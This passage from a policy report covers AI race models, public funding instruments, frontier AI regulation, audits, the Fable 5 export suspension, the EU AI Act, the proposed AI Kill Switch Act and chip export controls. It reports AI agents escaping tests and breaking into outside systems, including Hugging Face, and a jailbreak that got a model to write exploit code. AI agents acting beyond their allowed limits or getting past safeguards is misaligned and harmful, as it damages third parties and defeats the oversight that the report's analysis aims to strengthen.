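Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains s × e × ε/μ. But it might have won anyway, and those wins have become more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

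s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the result is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster, 1 − s, grows with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as μ grows, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and for public information, where everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

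| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

A race to develop AI is more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they know neither. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners on safety, as does a leader that sees a rival close behind. When enmity between teams is moderate, though, the race is safer if everyone's capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. This matters to a government that wants to fund public tests of AI models, because the results also show competitors how they compare.

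Later work is more favourable to openness. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. According to Jensen and colleagues, Emery-Xu and others found in a 2022 paper that publishing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

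The model in *Racing to the Precipice* does not include a government, but one can add a grant to it. With public information, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. A grant that raises the second team's capability by 0.2 would halve both the lead and the leader's safety level, while the same grant to the leader would raise its safety level to 0.6. Funding a new competitor can also add to the danger by increasing the number of teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. A government that spreads its money widely to avoid favouritism may therefore make a frontier race worse.

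Jensen and colleagues study subsidies more directly. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here safety means the odds that a developer causes no disaster, A and B are constants, α and β measure how much extra compute helps, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it improves. If α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of compute, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% when θ is 1.5. Cheaper compute for every developer therefore lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does, so nobody can say with much confidence which case applies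 to frontier AI.

A small subsidy to a single developer can raise the risk of disaster, because it intensifies the competition. A large enough subsidy removes the competition, which allows the favoured developer to be very safe. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the most careful developer usually helps if it is much more concerned about safety than its rivals, but often does harm if it is only somewhat more concerned. The leading companies already spend so much that a $10 billion subsidy is unlikely to put any of them beyond competition.

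*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that safety investment can raise the total risk through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, a state might choose to deploy a cautious system with a 2% risk of disaster over a more powerful one with a 10% risk. If researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 5%, which the state is willing to accept, it switches and the overall risk rises from 2% to 5%. If they had reduced it to 1%, switching would have made everyone safer. Any improvement to the powerful system would also have helped if the state had been using it all along. Safety funding is therefore most likely to backfire when it makes a system that developers had held back just safe enough for them to release. A government can guard against this by combining the funding with a rule about when developers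 may release such systems.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also disagree with the simple rule against ever helping the team in second place. When rivals are very hostile and the second-place team is fairly close behind, that team may gamble on an unsafe system, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When hostility is moderate or the second-place team is weak, that team tends to hold back unless it catches up.

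These results are theoretical and change with the assumptions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from people playing a simplified AI race. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The players had no customers, lawyers or regulators to worry about, so the result gives only limited support to claims about companies. In any case, the racing objection applies mainly to money for frontier developers. A grant to a hospital for using AI to study cancer has little effect on who builds the next frontier model.

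### What each instrument buys

| Instrument | What the government gets | How much control it has |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A research project that it has selected | It can set conditions, usually until the grant ends |
| Public computing centre | Machines, and staff to run them | It decides who uses them and can stop a job |
| Procurement | A product or service for its own use | It can negotiate the terms of the contract |
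| Equity stake | Part of a company's value and future profits | It depends on the voting rights |
| State-run or allied project | A model and the organisation that builds it | It can decide on training, security and release |

The largest current American example of grant funding is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) lists federal commitments from over 15 agencies, without a breakdown by year. The commitments include research awards, datasets and facilities for work on subjects such as childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the detection of biological threats. Some of the money will speed up the design of nuclear and conventional weapon components, so even a programme for applying AI to science needs the kind of selection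 described above.

The grants are fairly small. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) called for applications in March, and officials had selected 278 projects by July. If they award the full $293 million, the average grant will be about $1 million, which could pay for a research team but not a frontier training run. The Department of Energy (2026) also reports more than $800 million in commitments from partners. That figure combines direct funding with computing credits, expertise and access to AI models, so it is hard to tell how much the commitments cost the companies.

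Carl Coe, the Energy Department's chief of staff, wants much more money for the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026). The U.S. budget request for 2027 includes $1.2 billion for AI across the department, though Congress can change that amount. Public programmes can also crowd each other out. According to FYI, AIP's science policy news service, Congresswoman Deborah Ross supports Genesis but warned that cuts elsewhere would weaken it. The administration had proposed a 7% cut to the department's Office of Science for 2026 and ended billions of dollars in grants.

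A public computing centre gives a government more lasting influence, because the government can choose who uses it every year. Britain spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips that opened fully in 2025. If each chip counts as one H100, Isambard-AI has about 0.3% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of that year. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, it could still complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 110 days if it did nothing else. That is enough for a lot of university research, including experiments on making models safe, but not enough to match the leading AI developers.

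The European Union has larger plans. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion from public and private sources for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and by June it had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. If the chips were H100s, one gigafactory could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, roughly five times Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's training compute. However, a gigafactory that rents its machines to the highest bidder would do little for universities.

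Procurement suits a government that needs a particular service. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government can insist on security measures or independent tests before it pays, and a company may find it easiest to provide the same protections to all its customers. But a company with many other customers can turn down terms it dislikes.

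An equity stake gives the public a share of the profits if the company does well. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It used grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, so the deal added little new money. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants under certain conditions. It thus became a major shareholder but lost some of the control it had as a grant-maker.

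China makes much wider use of state investment funds. The third phase of its national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Registered capital is the amount investors have promised to a fund, and managers may take years to invest it.

Owning shares in an AI company can make a government less willing to regulate it, because strict rules could lower the value of the investment. The same applies to public wealth funds, which OpenAI suggested in April 2026 as one way to share the gains from AI. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank thinks the proposals deserve serious attention but calls OpenAI the most interested party in the discussion (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). Companies that stand to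 receive public money also lobby over how it is spent, so a government needs open competitions and published criteria to avoid favouritism.

### The Manhattan Project proposal

The most ambitious option is for the state to run the project itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Companies would still have done much of the work, since the commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted Congress to have the Defense Department give AI items the highest priority in national defence supply.

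The Genesis Mission came a year later, and its founding order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But Genesis mainly gives scientists AI tools and data. It does not place frontier development under state control or make AGI its goal, so it is much more modest than the programme the commission recommended.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, which is over 4% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. In 1942 no private company was close to building an atomic bomb, whereas a state AI project would start among several strong competitors. Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and capability matters as much as skimping on safety (μ = 1), adding a state team to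 five existing ones raises the risk of disaster from 80% to 83%. If the government instead merged the five into two, the risk would fall to 50%. A state project is therefore more promising if it replaces competing projects than if it adds to them.

An allied project could also reduce the number of competitors. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a joint effort by the United States, its allies and private companies could be safer and more legitimate than one led by a single state or by large technology companies. The project would still exclude China, and a rival that saw it as a bid for dominance might speed up its own work or try to sabotage the project. Secrecy offers limited protection. Hatz describes research by Ord on how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes from this that rivals would stay close behind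 a secret AI project too.

### What $10 billion can change

At Colossus's price of $35,000 per chip, $10 billion would buy about 286,000 H100s, a sixth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. They could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, twice Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. So a government could buy the hardware for one very large training run, but the building, electricity and staff would cost extra. The largest runs are also growing so fast that it would soon need to spend much more to keep up.

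The same money would achieve more in areas where companies spend little. It could fund 2,000 safety researchers for ten years at $500,000 a year each, including computing costs, or build more than 30 supercomputers like Isambard-AI. There may not be 2,000 suitable researchers available at once, so a government would have to increase the funding gradually while training more people.

Officials can also test whether a programme produces research that would not have happened otherwise. If they score applications and fund those above a cut-off, they can later compare the applicants just above it with those just below, who were probably about as good. If most of the rejected teams did the same work with private money, the grants changed little, and the government could move the funds to research that stopped without a grant. The Department of Energy could do this with the applicants for its Genesis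 grants if it kept the scores and tracked the teams it rejected.

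## How far can a government restrain AI companies on its own territory?

A government can restrain the AI companies on its territory in ways that range from accepting their voluntary promises to ordering them to stop. Stronger instruments give officials more power, but officials need better information to use them well. The table lists seven instruments, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What officials must know | What they must be able to do |
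|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | What the company has promised and whether it has kept its word | Publicise a broken promise or withhold contracts |
| Disclosure duty | Which companies the duty covers | Punish missing or false reports |
| Outside audit | Whether the auditors are competent and independent | Get the auditors into the company and act on their findings |
| Review before release | When a model is due and which dangers to test for | Test it quickly and keep it safe from theft |
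| Liability | Nothing in advance, but a court must later find out who caused the harm | Make the company pay |
| Licence | What a company must show to deserve permission | Refuse permission and detect unlicensed work |
| Order to stop | That a danger exists and who controls the model | Reach those people immediately and check that they obey |

A licence requirement keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, even if they take three months to decide. If officials can only order a company to stop, the model stays on the market during that delay.

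### Promises and compulsory reports

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the loss of government contracts.

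The main federal arrangement for testing models is voluntary too. Under Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The section of the order that sets out this arrangement states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a federal institute early access to their models, but that those agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the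 tests.

State legislators have been more active, introducing some 370 AI measures in 2026, according to *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents.

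California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fines alone are unlikely to make it report something embarrassing. A lawsuit by the state's attorney general and the resulting publicity might do so. California also counts loss of control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that exposed private data might not qualify.

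Congress could override these state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI oversight, would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants it to override only the weaker state laws. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico.

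### How much an audit can establish

A disclosure law gives officials the company's own account. An auditor can check that account, but how thoroughly depends on how much access the auditor has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

Audits today reach AAL-1 at best, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-3, they leave even fewer assumptions unchecked, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. If a company claims that nobody can steal its model weights, an AAL-1 auditor might read the security policy and question the people responsible for it, while an AAL-2 auditor might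 also inspect records and interview other staff.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the two highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A government that suspects a company of hiding something therefore can't rely on an audit to confirm the suspicion or rule it out. A law that requires "an audit" without specifying the level could also result in the weakest kind.

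Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring between the deep inspections, and fresh reviews after major releases or serious incidents. They also want auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally, since an unreleased model can cause harm too. Auditors may be reluctant to criticise the companies that pay them. One remedy would be a body that checks auditors' work and can revoke their accreditation, like the one the United States has for financial auditors.

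### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability lets a government restrain companies without deciding in advance what is safe. If a developer expects to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. But victims must show what happened and who was responsible, which is hard if only the developer has the records.

The developer must also be able to pay damages. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round. A company worth that much could compensate the victims of a very large accident, but a ten-person company that modified an open-weight model could not. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer that has to cover the losses will want to inspect the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle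 quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. A government needs some way to intervene before a catastrophe that no company or insurer could pay for.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, and ten days later his administration used a different law to require one company to get a licence.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

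On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence. The ban applied wherever they were and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. On 26 June, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

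The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the findings as minor. In later tests, Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack code, though Anthropic also had the most to gain from that result. S&P Global reports that Commerce Under Secretary Kessler told Congress the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

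The intervention led Anthropic to train a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The legal basis was weak. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence. Officials have regularly sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems with this letter. The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, yet the letter covered every foreign national. And a customer who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights or source code, so it is doubtful that the company has exported anything. Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's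 abilities through distillation. But its rules already exempt compiled software from the controls on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though people can sometimes work out its source code.

Anthropic complied with the order the same evening, long before one company sued on 23 June. The government had shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's count, using a legal theory that no court had tested. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. That objection applies better to open-weight models than to Fable, which ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so a single letter was enough to shut it down. But the Commerce Department can't switch off Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

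The order was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and a foreign researcher at Anthropic might have been the best person to fix it. A law written for the purpose could have required Anthropic to fix the jailbreak by a certain date, or to suspend only the model's programming functions.

The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI did so but objected to such a process as a long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). After the Anthropic letter, any such request was hard to see as purely voluntary.

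Anthropic was in a separate legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. If the government doesn't publish criteria for such orders, companies can't tell a safety decision from a political one. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and define a process. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is fair, transparent and based on technical facts.

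### What officials learn, and when

In the Fable case, the government heard about the jailbreak within days because Amazon had found it. Officials may wait much longer when only the developer has the evidence. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September.

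New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would not necessarily have helped Australia. The law doesn't require a company that reports to New York to tell a foreign government. The 72 hours also start only when the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. A shorter deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed what its agents did, so a government would also have to require companies to record their agents' actions and review the records.

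The attack on Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July, became public sooner because the victim disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The agents were taking part in an internal test of advanced hacking that used an unreleased model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered any of this, and a review before release might have come too late.

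Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies deserve some credit for publishing what they found, but a government that depends on voluntary publication can't know what other companies have left out.

### The European Union's powers

These incidents have been an early test of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion,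 which is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

In the most serious cases, the Commission can have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model under the European Commission's *Article 93*. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and if the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers to start with informal technical discussions. Starting informally is sensible for a misunderstanding about paperwork, but it may be too slow when a model is attacking other people's computers.

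In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. It was planning formal proceedings for December, or possibly January, according to unnamed officials and others cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even if the courts accept that reading, the Act would apply to these models only after something has gone wrong. Covering internal testing from the start would give officials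 a chance to prevent an escape, but they would have to inspect much more of a company's confidential research.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the Hugging Face attack prompted a bill to create an explicit shutdown power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January; otherwise, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

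The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials. Ordinary penalties could reach $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. For the developer with $50 billion in sales, the higher figure is about 15% of daily revenue.

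The bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation is about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Like a fixed compute threshold, the $100 million threshold will gradually miss more systems, in this case because computing gets cheaper.

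The revenue test creates another gap, because a powerful new model may have earned nothing yet. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The Hugging Face attack began in such a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it. Congress could fix this by covering any test incident that affects computers outside the company.

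Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants companies rather than any government to control the kill switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). The bill gives companies the technical means and lets the government order them to use it. The government's power matters when a company would lose a great deal of money by stopping, or disputes the danger, as Anthropic did in June. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers a kill switch "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring. The switch and monitoring work better together, because OpenAI could not have used a switch against its agents in time in July if it didn't know what they were doing.

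Some politicians who reject a general slowdown support a shutdown power. At an October event, Lieu and the Republican Brett Guthrie both said slowing AI development was not an option but backed a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

The rules discussed here compare as follows in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Main requirement | Strongest sanction |
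|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary government access before release | None |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force | Safety framework and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Safety framework and incident reports | $3 million per repeat violation |
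| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Transparency and reduction of systemic risks | Withdrawal of a model, and fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Ability to shut down, and incident reports | Shutdown order, and $20 million a day for defying it |

### Why companies ask for common limits

Some of the companies these rules would restrain have asked for limits. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported.

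A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but slowing down would set it back much more. The leading models are only about four months apart, so a company that alone accepted a 30-day delay before each release could lose a quarter of its lead, as well as customers and staff to less careful competitors. If every company had to accept the same delay, their order would stay much the same, so all of them may prefer a common limit even though none wants to slow down first.

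Companies can't easily agree among themselves to hold back their products, because such an agreement may break antitrust law and each company would have to trust the others to keep it. A government can impose the limit on all of them and punish violators. But Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang fear that such rules would mainly shield the leading companies, so officials should check whether a proposed rule would reduce a danger. A limit on how fast the largest developers may scale up would be harder to explain as self-protection than an expensive licence required of every developer.

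### Waiting to learn more

Officials often have to decide before anyone knows how dangerous a technology is. In "Regulating Transformative Technologies", the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might also cause a disaster. Society learns about the risk over time. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. It is therefore best to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as the fear of disaster recedes. Companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the harm.

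A simple example shows the value of waiting. Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion in benefits each year for ten years, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and would instead cause a net loss of $150 billion. Releasing it now has an expected value of

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = $75 billion

If the government waits a year and tests reliably reveal whether the model is dangerous, it can release the model only if it is safe. One year of benefits is lost, and the expected value is

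0.9 × 90 = $81 billion

Waiting is better by $6 billion. But if the tests would catch a dangerous model only half the time, the expected value of waiting falls to $73.5 billion, and releasing the model now is better. The case for delay therefore depends on how much people will learn during it. There is little reason to pause without a plan for research or testing, unless people can use the time to prepare in other ways, such as repairing vulnerable software.

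In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster technological growth can justify slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. They find that a single rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough. A government might reasonably let an AI model draft advertisements but bar it from power stations. Such rules offer less protection against a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

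Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former US Under Secretary for Science, accepts rules on how people use AI but is sceptical about restraining its development. He doubts that safety tests before release can be effective, because models have so many uses and the technology changes so fast. No test can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every respect, but officials can still test for a few severe dangers, such as skill at cyberattacks, and a failed test is a good reason to ask for better safeguards.

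Koonin also warns that a company that dislikes supervision could move abroad, spread its work over several places or publish its model's weights. Bank supervisors have leverage because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Moving would still be slow and expensive for frontier developers, because they depend on huge data centres, many of them in the United States, and on American and European customers. Small developers can move much more easily, and any developer can publish its weights almost at once.

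Others fear that regulation will suppress innovation and help the largest firms. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of sales for a developer with $50 billion in sales, but half of sales for a start-up with $10 million. California, New York and the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act try to avoid this by setting high thresholds. Regulators can also become dependent on the companies they supervise. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to provide staff and computing power for government testing. This will help officials understand its models, but evaluators who rely on a company's equipment may hesitate to anger it. Governments can reduce that risk by paying for their own experts and computers.

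Koonin's own proposals are stricter than his criticism suggests. He would have American developers keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and share them confidentially with a government body. He also sees merit in letting supervisors require changes before a problem becomes a public crisis. He objects mainly to rules that slow Western developers without slowing others, which he calls "strategic abdication". This objection hardly applies to incident reports and audits, which take the leading developers little time. It applies much more strongly to a one-year delay, since Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

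## What can a government do about AI developers abroad?

A government can't license a laboratory in another country or order it to stop training a model. But it has authority over its own citizens and companies, and a foreign laboratory may want to hire them, raise money from them, buy their products or sell to them.

The United States restricts all four kinds of dealing with China. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Treasury rules in force since January 2025 forbid most American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and require investors to report deals where the figure is above 10²³. The training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 falls between the two limits, so an investment in Moonshot would be legal but reportable if judged on that model alone. China's large state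 funds can replace much of the money that Americans withhold.

Governments can also close their markets to foreign developers. Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and several governments, including some US states, have banned it from official devices. Such bans take customers away from a developer, but they do little to stop people from using an open-weight model. Chips are much harder to copy than software, so the main American controls are on chips.

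### From the technical limit to the penalty

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since late 2023, a data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. Some slower chips with high performance for their area also need one.

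Companies design products around such limits. The original October 2022 rule also depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed those connections and sold the modified chips in China. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, then at RAND, says that the modified chips were just as effective as the banned ones and that the United States lost a year because of this mistake.

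A company that wants to export a chip above the limit applies to BIS. For years BIS by default refused applications for China, but in January 2026 it began to consider Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), an applicant must check its customers, have the chips tested in the United States, and certify that American buyers have enough supply. BIS also asks for a list of remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

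Officials then have to find out whether the chips stay with the approved buyer. Only eight American export control officers worked abroad last year, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. The number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and could reach 65 a year later if Congress pays for the extra officers. In December 2025, one officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company had sent the servers to China, and it showed the officer dummies with stickers from the real ones.

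Violators risk fines, prison or a place on a trade blacklist, which cuts them off from American suppliers. In November 2026, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they can affect a Taiwanese factory's sale to a Chinese designer. The factory has good reason to obey because it depends on American customers and equipment. After BIS tightened its rules for chip factories in November, TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan are among the few other governments with this kind of leverage, because their companies also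 make things that chip production requires.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

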